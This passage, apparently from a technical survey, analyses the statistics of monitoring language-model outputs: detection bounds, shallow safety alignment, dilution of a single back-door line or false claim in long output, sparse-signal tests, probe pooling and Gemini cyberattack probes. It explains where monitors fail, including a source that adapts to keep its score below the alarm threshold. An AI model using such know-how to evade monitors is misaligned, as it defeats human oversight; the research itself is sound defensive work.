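The test still distinguished the models' text from human writing well. Radvand and colleagues took 500 passages from each of three collections (news, Wikipedia text and stories) and had three models continue the first 30 tokens of each passage. With at most 1% of human texts wrongly attributed to the model, the test identified 72% to 100% of the model's texts, depending on the model and the collection. The hardest case was Qwen 32B on Wikipedia passages, where an earlier detector called Binoculars identified only 26%.

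In those experiments, the monitor had the model's exact probabilities. A larger experiment used a small substitute model, Falcon-RW-1B, to score about six million texts, most of them from 11 other models. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected 82.5% of the machine-written texts on average. When an attacker swapped words for synonyms, it detected 48.6%. The theorem doesn't cover this use, because it requires the probabilities of the model being detected.

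### How much text the published bounds require

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* extends its theorem for independent samples to dependent sentences. It treats a text as a series of independent blocks, such as paragraphs on different topics, and allows the sentences within each block to depend on one another. The expected score of the next sentence is ρ times the average of the earlier scores in the block, plus (1 − ρ) times the overall mean. If ρ is 0, the sentences behave as if they were independent.

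The proof considers a monitor that counts suspicious sentences and places its threshold halfway between the counts it expects under P and Q. Let δ be the total variation distance for one sentence. Let S be the sum, over all blocks, of ρ times one less than the number of sentences in the block. The proof then implies

smallest average error ≤ 2 exp(−2(nδ/2 − S)²/n),  as long as S < nδ/2

For the original sentence checker, δ is 0.09. With independent sentences, the bound guarantees an average error of 1% after about 1,300 sentences, although the exact calculation gives only a little over 100. With blocks of five sentences and ρ = 0.03, the guarantee takes about 6,000. For these blocks, the bound gives no guarantee at any length if ρ is above 0.056, because S grows at least as fast as nδ/2. For one long block, the limit on ρ is about δ/2, or 0.045. The theorem therefore covers only very weak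 dependence when single sentences carry little evidence. Where the bound fails, a monitor that uses the conditional probabilities may still detect misbehaviour.

The paper states its requirements in terms of AUROC, which it calculates as ½ + TV − TV²/2. This formula gives an upper limit that even the best monitor may not reach. For one sentence of the checker, the formula gives 0.586, while the true AUROC is 0.545.

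In the paper's experiments, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from about 0.5 on short excerpts to about 0.9 on longer ones. Paraphrasing lowered performance by roughly 15%, but longer texts remained easier to detect. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two independent passages from the same source instead of one. The paper also gives estimates of the best achievable AUROC based on the frequencies of word sequences, which are 0.58 for single words and 0.97 for sequences of six. The six-word estimate is probably too high, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a few hundred passages, so two samples from the same author would also look very different.

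Radvand and colleagues' second theorem covers the case where the monitor knows the probabilities of all the candidate models. Their test attributes the text to the model that gives it the lowest perplexity. With two candidates, this is the likelihood ratio test with a threshold of zero. The theorem assumes that each token's probability is either zero or at least some small minimum, and that the dₜ average at least g nats per token over the text. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality would give a poor bound because −log P can be very large for a rare token. The proof instead uses the fact that a model seldom writes tokens to which it gives a tiny probability.

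For small g, the main part of the resulting bound is

2 exp(−N(g/2)²/(c log K)²)

where N is the number of tokens, K is the size of the vocabulary, and c is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. A similar term depends on the minimum probability. If c were 1, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a gap of 0.02 nats would require about six million tokens to bring this term down to 1%.

Radvand and colleagues' bound on the errors depends on N · g², where N is the length of the text and g is the gap. When g = N^(−1/2), this product equals 1 at every length, so the bound doesn't fall as the text grows. It therefore doesn't support their remark that errors still become exponentially small when the gap shrinks at this rate.

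A different argument shows that the errors do vanish in this case. Suppose again that every log-ratio is between −2 and 2. Then, given the earlier tokens, the average of exp(−ℓₜ/2) under Q is at most exp(−dₜ/6). Combining these factors token by token, as in the martingale proof, gives a miss rate of at most exp(−Ng/6), which depends on g instead of g². With g = N^(−1/2), this bound is exp(−√N/6), or about 0.5% for 1,000 tokens and 6 in 100 million for 10,000. If the only restriction is a minimum probability of one in ten billion, the 6 becomes about 45, but the errors still vanish.

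In practice, a few hundred tokens were enough to tell ordinary models apart. Radvand and colleagues had LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Falcon and Qwen3 write 300-token continuations of news and Wikipedia passages. The test wrongly attributed to each model at most 2% of the other models' texts. It recognised nearly all of the texts by LLaMA2 and Qwen3, but missed 14% of LLaMA3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts. These models differ in training data and size, so the gaps between them may be much larger than 0.02 nats per token. A model and a subtly misbehaving copy could be far closer. All the texts were the same length, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the errors fall as texts grow longer.

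## When more text stops adding evidence

The proof that misses become exponentially rare for dependent text assumed that the sum of the dₜ, each token's average evidence given the earlier text, grows in proportion to length. That assumption can fail if the evidence per token fades as the response goes on, or if one hidden cause affects the whole response, so that later sentences mostly repeat the evidence in earlier ones.

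### Three ways for the total to grow

Averaging dₜ over texts from Q and summing the averages across positions gives K, the total D(Q‖P) for the whole output. If every token contributes the same amount d, K is nd. If token t contributes c/t, K grows only like c log n. If each token contributes a fixed fraction of what the previous one did, K stays below a finite limit.

K puts a floor under the errors of every monitor, known as the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

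α + β ≥ ½ exp(−K)

The proof starts from the overlap Σ min{P(x), Q(x)}, which is the smallest possible value of α + β. At every x, the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger equals P(x)Q(x), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))² ≤ Σ min{P(x), Q(x)} · Σ max{P(x), Q(x)}

The last sum is at most 2, because P and Q each sum to one. The left-hand sum is the average of exp(−½ log[Q(x)/P(x)]) under Q. The average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average, so the left-hand sum is at least exp(−K/2), and its square is at least exp(−K). Dividing by 2 gives the result. The same argument works with D(P‖Q), so K can be whichever divergence is smaller.

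When K = nd, the floor on α + β falls exponentially with length, so it does not prevent the errors from doing the same. When K = c log n, the floor is ½n^(−c), so the errors can shrink no faster than a power of the length. When K approaches a finite limit, the floor stays above zero, and more text cannot push the errors below it. If K never exceeds 1 nat, α + β is at least 0.18 at any length, and if K never exceeds 3 nats, it is at least 0.025.

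These figures overstate how much a monitor can catch if it must also keep false alarms rare. An alarm is a yes-or-no score, so by the data-processing inequality its divergence can't exceed that of the text. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a monitor therefore catches at most 36% of misbehaving outputs when D(Q‖P) is 1 nat, and at most 77% when it is 3 nats.

An example with exact error rates shows how much the three cases differ. Suppose each token has an independent score that follows a bell curve of the same width under P and Q, but with a higher mean under Q. The first token contributes 1 nat in every case, and the gap between the means then stays the same or shrinks. The table gives the smallest average error.

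| Tokens | 1 nat at every token | 1/t nats at token t | Half as much at each new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 11% | 16% |
| 100 | about 10⁻¹² | 5.4% | 16% |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻¹¹⁰ | 2.7% | 16% |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁸ | 1.3% | 16% |

In the middle column, 10,000 tokens give the monitor about as much evidence as ten tokens do in the first column. In the last column, tokens after the first few add no evidence.

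### A model with a cap on its divergence

Some training methods limit K directly. A developer who trains a model to earn a reward usually wants it to stay close to a reference model, the version before this training, so that it keeps its other abilities. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) analyses the model that earns the highest expected reward while its KL divergence from the reference model, measured over the whole output, is at most Δ.

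Suppose the reward has a flaw and the trained model learns to exploit it. Then Q is the trained model, P is the reference model, and K is at most the cap Δ. No monitor can get α + β below ½ exp(−Δ), however long the response is. Yang and colleagues studied how the best policy behaves as outputs grow longer, assuming that tokens are independent and that the reward adds up over them. Under these assumptions, the policy divides the cap evenly, so each of m tokens gets Δ/m. With a cap of 3 nats, each token gets 0.3 nats in a ten-token reply and 0.003 in a 1,000-token reply, so both replies contain the same total evidence.

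They also proved that, for long outputs, this policy behaves like a much simpler method called best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. The matching N is exp(Δ), or about 20 for a cap of 3 nats. Best-of-N can return an output only if it is one of the N drawn, so no output becomes more than N times as probable as under the reference model. A monitor with a false alarm rate of α therefore catches at most a share Nα of best-of-N's outputs. For N = 20 and α = 1%, that is 20%, far below the 77% that the general bound allows.

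The floor falls as the cap on divergence rises. With a cap of 10 nats, the floor is about 0.00002, which is too low to matter. A limit of 0.01 nats per token, rather than on the whole output, would let a 1,000-token response reach 10 nats. Developers often penalise divergence instead of capping it, and a penalty allows a large total divergence if the reward is large enough.

### Divergence by token position

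Researchers have measured where in a response the divergence lies when P is a model with safety training, which normally refuses harmful requests, and Q is its base model, the version without that training.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused such requests wrote the answers. At each position in an answer, the researchers calculated the KL divergence between the base and safety-trained models' next-token distributions, given the request and the answer so far. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

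This curve shows how much the two versions' predictions differ once a harmful answer is under way. Summing it does not give K, because K averages over text that P or Q wrote. The safety-trained Llama would hardly ever have written these answers, since it opened 96.1% of its own responses to the requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Another measurement by Qi and colleagues comes closer to K. They trained the safe Llama further on 100 harmful examples, let the resulting model write its own answers, and calculated its divergence from the safe model at each position. With the new model as Q and the safe one as P, the average divergence at each position is exactly the average dₜ. This average was also largest at the start.

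Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same pattern in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B. On 500 of the model's own responses to harmful requests, they measured the divergence between the model and a copy that had safety instructions in its prompt, using a symmetric measure that combines both directions. The divergence spiked within the first ten tokens and decayed after position 30. Some of the largest values occurred at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly".

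Early evidence can still be strong. Suppose a misbehaving version of Llama used one of the two refusal openings only 10% of the time. A monitor that raised an alarm at any other opening would have a false alarm rate of 3.9% and a miss rate of 10% after a handful of words.

Later text also becomes weaker evidence only of which model wrote it. If the safe model does start on a harmful answer, it continues much as the base model would, so the rest of the answer is of little help in telling the two models apart. A reader can still recognise dangerous instructions at any position.

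### Why the divergence fades

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, traces the fade to what training rewards. Suppose every complete output has a harm score between 0 and 1, and training minimises

λ · (expected harm) + (KL divergence from the base model)

where λ sets how much harm counts. After each token, the expected harm of the finished output goes up or down. Young calls the average squared change at token t the harm information, Iₜ. The expected harm is a martingale, so these amounts add up to the variance of the harm score over the whole output. If the first k tokens settle whether the output is harmful, Iₜ is zero from then on, and training has no reason to change the later tokens. For small λ, Young proves that the divergence at position t is at most of the order of λ²Iₜ.

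This implies a limit on the total divergence, because a score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼ at any length. The limit holds even when λ is large. The exact solution multiplies each output's base probability by exp(−λ · harm) and rescales the results to sum to one. Its total divergence from the base model is at most λ²/8 nats.

For example, suppose 30% of a base model's answers to some request are harmful and score 1, while the rest score 0. With λ = 5, ideal training cuts the harmful share to 0.3%, but the trained model's total divergence from the base model is only 0.34 nats. Training doesn't change the relative probabilities among harmless answers or among harmful ones, so the best way to tell which model wrote a single answer is to check whether it is harmful. This test identifies the base model 30% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, and longer answers don't improve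 it.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They argue that once a response has started as a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model already predicts the rest with confidence, so training has little left to correct. For each of 256 harmful instructions, they took a ready-made refusal and a ready-made harmful answer and measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Their proof assumes probabilities close to 1, but the measured ones were nearer 0.5, so the data support only a weaker version of the theorem.

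A result from Qi and colleagues also supports this. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal. An earlier account, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), traces the cause to how training calculates corrections, with early tokens receiving stronger ones because they affect every later prediction.

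These explanations don't require the divergence to be at the very start. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then a reply. The divergence between these models and untrained ones given the same instructions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. This fits Young's theory, in which training changes the tokens that determine the outcome.

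The match is approximate because Ma and colleagues took the position of the decision from the trained model's responses, but scored all models on the base model's responses so that the words would be the same. The base model begins to answer at once and writes no assessment or decision.

### Training that spreads the divergence out

The fade comes from particular training objectives and does not occur under others. Young proposes an extra penalty at every position for failing to turn back towards a refusal after a harmful opening. The penalty at position t has weight γ^(t−1), and where the outcome is already settled, the divergence is proportional to the square of the weight. With γ = 1, the weight stays constant, so the total divergence can grow in proportion to length. With γ = 0.9, the weights shrink geometrically, and their squares add up to at most 5.3 times the first square.

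*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used 200 unsafe responses to measure the effect of a training method called Staged-Competence. At each token, it computed the log-likelihood ratio ℓₜ, which is the log-probability under the model without safety training minus the log-probability under the safe model, P. Between positions 20 and 100, the ratio averaged 3.3 nats per token with the baseline training and 9.0 with Staged-Competence.

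At the baseline rate of 3.3 nats per token, 80 tokens add over 260 nats, so in these models the text after the opening still added a lot of evidence. These averages describe a fixed set of unsafe responses, though, and could differ for text that one of the models wrote itself.

### One cause behind the whole response

Evidence can also run out when the average dₜ stays high. Suppose the sentence checker can't detect a fifth of misbehaving responses, perhaps because they use technical vocabulary it can't interpret. It marks 1% of sentences in those responses, the same rate as in acceptable text, and 10% in the rest, as before.

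With the earlier thresholds, which keep false alarms below 1%, the monitor now misses 79% of misbehaving responses at ten sentences, 53% at 30 and 22% at 100. Beyond 100 sentences the miss rate barely falls, because the marks in the blind fifth of misbehaving responses have the same distribution as under P. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate therefore catches only 1% of that fifth, and its overall miss rate is at least 19.8% at any length.

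The KL divergence D(Q‖P) keeps growing by about 0.115 nats per sentence, because four fifths of the misbehaving responses supply more evidence with every sentence. But D(P‖Q) cannot exceed log 5, or 1.6 nats, because every pattern of marks is at least a fifth as probable under Q as under P. For a fixed false alarm rate, the exponent in Stein's lemma is D(P‖Q) per sentence, which goes to zero. A developer who looked only at the average score of misbehaving responses would see it rise steadily and could easily overlook the floor on the miss rate.

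A common rule of thumb describes shared causes by correlation. If the scores of any two sentences have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one score. The average is therefore only as precise as one from

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sentences. This effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.05, 100 sentences count as 17, 1,000 count as just under 20, and no response counts as more than 20.

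If scores follow bell curves with means half a standard deviation apart, and the threshold is halfway between the means, the average error with 100 independent sentences is 0.6%. With ρ = 0.05 it is 15%, and adding more sentences never brings it below 13%.

The formula is a heuristic about variance and does not give error exponents. It assumes the same correlation between every pair of sentences, however far apart. If only neighbouring sentences resemble each other, the effective sample size keeps growing with the text. The formula can also hide the effect of rare failures. If the checker cannot detect 1% of misbehaving responses instead of 20%, the correlation between marks is only about 0.0009, which limits the effective sample size to roughly 1,100 sentences. With that many independent sentences, misses would be rarer than one in a billion, but the actual miss rate can't fall below about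 1%.

### Several outputs instead of one longer one

If each response has its own independently drawn hidden cause, a monitor can get past the floor by reading several responses. For example, it could read three responses of 100 sentences each, from a source that misbehaves in all of them, and raise an alarm if any one has at least five marks. The false alarm rate is then about 1%, and the miss rate is 0.22³, also about 1%. With the same amount of text in a single 300-sentence response, the miss rate is about 20%.

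The same applies to the other floors in this section. The total divergence of m independent outputs is m times that of one, so ½ exp(−K) becomes ½ exp(−mK). In the example where training cut harmful answers from 30% to 0.3%, a set of ten separate answers includes at least one harmful answer 97% of the time for the base model and about 3% of the time for the trained model.

Auditors trying to identify a model can collect independent samples. *SLICE* (2026) deals with companies that advertise one language model but secretly send some queries to a cheaper one. Its test data contain 28,000 replies per model and prompt, each from a separate call with no conversation history, so a model's replies to the same prompt are independent draws from one distribution. The prompts ask for random output, and each model produces its own patterns in response, so one short reply is strong evidence of which model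 wrote it. But no single reply, however long, can show what share of queries goes to the cheaper model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how many replies such an audit needs when 30% of them come from a substitute. The audit checked after every reply, using an e-process with a false alarm rate of 5%. It stopped after about 28 replies on average when the substitute was a model of another size from the same family, and after about 68 when it was a different model. It detected more than 99% of substitutions within 200 replies in both cases. When the two sources differed only in temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, it detected about 1%, because each reply added so little evidence that even 200 independent replies provided very little in total.

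In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a change in general behaviour. They removed the safety training from three models in small steps and saved ten altered versions of each. Their test sent the same prompts to the original and the altered version and compared how toxic the replies were. It usually needed hundreds of prompts, but fewer when the change was larger. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

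An auditor can do better by choosing prompts where the model is likely to fail. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor pick each query based on earlier results. They assume that the scores of the responses are independent once the queries are fixed. Some of their audits reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

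Suppose a model should fail at most 10% of the time on any type of query, and the auditor has found a type on which it fails 30% of the time. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.78. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the ratio has to reach 20, which takes about 20 queries on average.

All of these results assume that the source doesn't adapt to the detector. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) showed that a source that can compute the test's score can keep that score below the alarm threshold.

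Separate outputs also don't help when they all share the same hidden cause. If the model always writes in the vocabulary that the checker can't interpret, a thousand responses provide no more evidence than one. If a model misbehaves only on a type of query that the auditor never tries, every response in the audit will look acceptable. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against treating a pass as proof that a model is robust, unless the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failure if one existed.

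## One bad passage in a long output

A single made-up claim in a report, or a single line of code that opens a back door, gets harder to find as the output around it grows.

Suppose a monitor gives each sentence a score that follows a standard bell curve if the sentence is true. One false sentence somewhere in the output has its score raised by three standard deviations. The monitor may raise a false alarm on at most 1% of outputs, and it can compare either the highest or the average score with a threshold.

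| Sentences | Threshold for the highest score | Caught by highest score | Caught by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 46% | 8% |
| 100 | 3.7 | 24% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 4% | 1% |

The highest score becomes less useful as the output grows because each additional good sentence is another chance of a false alarm. With 100 sentences, the threshold has to be high enough that a good sentence exceeds it only once in 10,000 times. A monitor that kept the one-sentence threshold of 2.3 would raise a false alarm on 63% of good 100-sentence outputs. The average does worse because the good sentences dilute the bad one. In 100 sentences, one bad sentence raises the average by 0.03, while chance alone typically moves it by 0.1.

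This is consistent with the earlier argument that extra text can't hurt the best monitor, because that argument relied on the monitor being able to ignore the extra text. Here a longer output adds places where the false sentence could be, so the monitor can't safely ignore any of them. If the false sentence were known to be among the first 100 sentences, the monitor could skip the other 9,900 and still catch it 24% of the time.

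### The cost of searching

Let Lᵢ be the likelihood ratio the monitor would use if it knew that any false sentence had to be sentence i. If all n places are equally likely, Q is an average of n distributions, and the likelihood ratio for the whole output is

L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)/n

Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2009) use an average of this kind in *On combinatorial testing problems* to derive the best test for a hidden set of "contaminated" observations. When the term for the true place j is much larger than the others, log L is about log Lⱼ − log n. A monitor that doesn't know the place therefore loses about log n nats of evidence, which is 4.6 nats for 100 sentences and 9.2 for 10,000.

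The same penalty appears in the false alarm rate. Under P, each Lᵢ reaches a level c with probability at most 1/c, so the largest of the n reaches c with probability at most n/c. A monitor that uses the largest Lᵢ can therefore keep its false alarm rate at or below α by setting its threshold at c = n/α, which is log n + log(1/α) nats.

A score raised by μ standard deviations provides μ²/2 nats of evidence on average, or 4.5 nats in the example. Having to search an output of about 90 sentences cancels all of this evidence, because log 90 is also about 4.5.

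A cleverer monitor can't avoid the loss. The total variation distance between P and Q is half the average of |L − 1| under P, which is at most half the standard deviation of L. The n terms are independent under P, and each has variance exp(μ²) − 1, so

TV ≤ ½ √((exp(μ²) − 1)/n)

For μ = 3 and a million sentences, this is 0.045, so no monitor's power can exceed its false alarm rate by more than 4.5 percentage points.

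Because log n grows slowly, a somewhat longer bad passage makes up for a much longer output. In the sentence-checker example, a bad passage provides an average of 0.144 nats of evidence per sentence. If the passage's location is known, the monitor needs about 32 bad sentences to reach the 4.6 nats required for a 1% false alarm rate. If the passage could start at any of 1,000 places, the monitor needs about 80 bad sentences, and with a million places it needs about 128.

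### Misbehaviour that keeps coming back

More text does help detection if bad sentences keep appearing as the output grows. Suppose each sentence from a misbehaving source has only a 10% chance of being bad, so the sentence checker's overall marking rate under Q is 1.9% instead of 10%. The miss rate still falls exponentially for a fixed false alarm rate, but D(P‖Q) drops from 0.071 to 0.0026 nats per sentence. A tenfold reduction in misses therefore takes about 880 sentences instead of 32.

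A tenth of the bad sentences thus leaves only about a twenty-seventh of the exponent. To see why, let s be the share of bad sentences and L the likelihood ratio of one sentence, bad against good. The likelihood ratio of a sentence from the mixed source is 1 + s(L − 1). For small s, the average of its negative logarithm under P is about

−s · (average of L − 1) + ½s² · (average of (L − 1)²)

L averages 1 under P, so the first part is zero and the exponent is about half the square of the share times the average of (L − 1)². That average is called the χ²-divergence, and it is 0.82 for the checker. The approximation improves as the share shrinks. Reducing the share from 10% to 1% makes the exponent 68 times smaller, and at 1% it takes about 60,000 sentences to reduce misses tenfold.

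Ligo, Moustakides and Veeravalli (2015), in *Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, proved that a similar law holds when the share s of bad sentences shrinks as the text grows. If the evidence is weak, the likelihood ratio test's false alarm and miss rates both fall roughly like exp(−ns²χ²/8). They also showed that no monitor's miss rate can fall faster than about exp(−ns), because a misbehaving source sometimes produces an output with no bad sentences.

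Having fewer bad sentences slows detection less when the evidence is decisive. The better checker described earlier never marks a good sentence, so a single mark is decisive. Its exponent is 0.105 when every sentence is bad and 0.010 when 10% are, a fall in proportion to the share of bad sentences rather than to the square of that share.

Bad sentences may also come in bursts. Bajović, He and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal detection and error exponents for hidden multi-state processes*, analysed a signal in noise that switches between two levels and stays at each for a random time. They wanted to recognise a dishwasher in a household's electricity readings. The number of possible switching patterns grows exponentially, but the likelihood ratio can be computed as a product of matrices, one per observation. The miss exponent is given by the product's Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run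 rate at which it grows or shrinks.

### Weak signals scattered through the text

The number of bad sentences can also grow, but more slowly than the output. This case lies between a single bad sentence and a constant share of bad sentences, and statisticians call it sparse signal detection. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, describe the main result, which they credit to Yuri Ingster.

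Suppose an output of n sentences contains about n^(1−b) bad ones at random places, with b between ½ and 1. Each has its score raised by √(2r log n) standard deviations. For very long outputs, there is a sharp boundary:

- if b is at most ¾, detection is possible when r > b − ½;
- if b is above ¾, it is possible when r > (1 − √(1 − b))².

Above the boundary, both error rates of the likelihood ratio test go to zero. Below it, the sum of the two error rates, α + β, goes to 1 for every test, so in the limit no monitor does better than one that ignores the text.

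*The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) points out that consecutive bad sentences are much easier to find than scattered ones. This is because they can be arranged in fewer ways. In an output of 10,000 sentences, a run of ten can be in about 10,000 places, and searching them takes 9.2 nats of evidence. Ten scattered sentences can be arranged in so many ways that searching them all would take 77 nats. Detection doesn't require finding every bad sentence, so the evidence actually needed is lower, about 23 nats at the detection boundary. The table applies the long-text formulas to 10,000 sentences.

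| Bad sentences | Rise needed if scattered | Rise needed if consecutive |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4 standard deviations | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

These limits can be a poor guide at realistic lengths. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected strength of the signal for b = ½ and r = 0.05, a case on the detectable side. Even with ten billion observations, the expected strength was 2.3, below the approximate alarm threshold of 2.5.

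Averaging the scores fails throughout this range because it needs more than about √n bad sentences, or 100 in 10,000. Taking the highest score is as good as any method only up to about n^(1/4) bad sentences, or ten in 10,000. Between these limits, a better test is "higher criticism", the statistician John Tukey's idea of comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance. His example was a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, though chance alone would produce an average of 12.5.

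A monitor can apply this idea by first converting each score to a p-value, the probability that a good sentence would score at least as high. For each level t, it compares the share of p-values below t with t itself:

√n · (share of p-values below t − t) / √(t(1 − t))

The test then takes the largest result over a range of levels. Donoho and Jin proved that it works everywhere above the boundary, even when we don't know how many bad sentences there are or how far their scores are raised. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended the result to many kinds of scores that don't follow bell curves.

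Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, used higher criticism to find a few human sentences in an article by an AI. Here P is an article written entirely by the AI, and each sentence's score is its log-perplexity under a small language model. With 5% false alarms, the test had some power when 10% of the sentences in a 50-sentence article were written by people. It was more accurate than the smallest p-value alone and also beat a classifier trained on whole articles.

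An editor then revised 18 AI-written biographies of 51 to 80 sentences, changing 10% to 29% of the sentences in each. The higher criticism statistic was larger for the edited version in every pair. With the better of two scoring models, the test flagged 12 of the edited versions at the 5% level, but it also flagged three of the originals, when about one would be expected by chance. The p-values may therefore have been slightly inaccurate, though 18 articles are too few to be sure.

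The smallest p-value flagged none of them because Kashtan and Kipnis had only about 100 reference sentences of each length, so no p-value could be much below 1%. Searching 60 sentences with a 5% false alarm rate requires a p-value below 0.1%. Any monitor that relies on the most suspicious sentence needs more examples of good sentences as outputs get longer.

Watermarks that someone has partly edited away also leave a sparse signal. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tested the usual detectors, which add up scores, on 400-token texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms cut the share of watermarked texts detected from 87.8% to 64.7%. Replacing the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest signal cut it to 30.2%.

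Their theory covers autoregressive text, in which the strength of the signal varies from token to token. Suppose a share n^(−p) of a text's n tokens keeps the watermark, and the model gives all but its most likely token a combined probability of about n^(−q). Detection is possible if 2p + q < 1, but detectors that add up token scores need p + q < ½. For 10,000 tokens and q = 0.2, ignoring constant factors, the best test needs about 2.5% of the tokens to keep the watermark, while detectors that add up scores need about 6.3%. A test similar to higher criticism reaches the 2p + q < 1 limit.

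### Ways of pooling token scores

Many practical monitors are activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe typically computes something for each token, then combines, or pools, the results into one score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the common pooling methods. The best method depends on how the misbehaviour is spread over the text.

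| Method | Score for the whole text | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average over all tokens | Misbehaviour throughout |
| Maximum | Highest token score | One very suspicious token |
| Rolling window | Highest average over any window of fixed length | One passage about as long as the window |
| Attention | Average with weights that the probe learns | Telltale tokens in texts about as long as the training examples |
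| Last token | Score at the final token | Misbehaviour still reflected in the model's final state |

Suppose ten consecutive sentences out of 1,000 have their scores raised by 1.5 standard deviations. At a 1% false alarm rate, the mean of all 1,000 scores detects this passage about 3% of the time, and the highest single score detects it about 4% of the time. A rolling average over ten sentences detects it at least 68% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise and the passage then stands out by 4.7 standard deviations. With a window of 100 sentences, it stands out by only 1.5 standard deviations.

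If the length of the passage is unknown, the monitor can try windows of every length. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, showed that using a single threshold for all windows wastes statistical power. There are many more separate short windows than long ones, so chance peaks in short windows raise the threshold for all of them. Lower thresholds for longer windows solve this. The search then requires about log(n/k) nats of extra evidence for a passage of k sentences in an output of n sentences, and almost none for a passage that fills much of the output. The section on live monitoring covers a similar choice of window for a monitor that reads while the model writes.

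Pooling also affects what a probe learns. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained hallucination detectors that compute 256 features for each token, then take either the mean or the maximum of each feature across the tokens. They proved that if only s of the T tokens in a hallucinated response carry a signal, the squared size of the training correction is on the order of (T/s)² times larger with the maximum than with the mean. With the mean, tokens without a signal weaken both the correction from each example and the final score.

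The maximum did better than the mean in all 12 of Fujikawa and Sato's comparisons on short answers and in all six on longer ones. For responses by Mistral-Nemo-12B with a limit of 256 tokens, the AUROC was 0.750 with the maximum and 0.669 with the mean. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the figures were 0.849 and 0.728. The gap was much smaller for the other two models, at 0.01 to 0.05. Both methods improved with length for Mistral-Nemo, but Fujikawa and Sato warn against attributing this to length alone, because the prompts and the share of hallucinated responses also changed.

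### Google DeepMind's probes on long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested how well probes trained on short texts work on very long ones. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They monitor the model's input rather than its output, but dilution works the same way in both.

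The researchers made the long test prompts by combining short requests with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the attack request came before the code, after it, or just before the last block. The researchers used no long prompts to train most of the probes or to set the alarm thresholds.

| Probe | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
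|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention in a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean missed nearly every long attack, as expected when a short request is averaged with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The attention probe failed similarly because its weights must add up to one. If a telltale token has 22,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it gets 69% of the total weight among 10,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. In Kramár and colleagues' results, this probe raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed 88% of attacks, which contradicts their statement that it triggers too often on such inputs.

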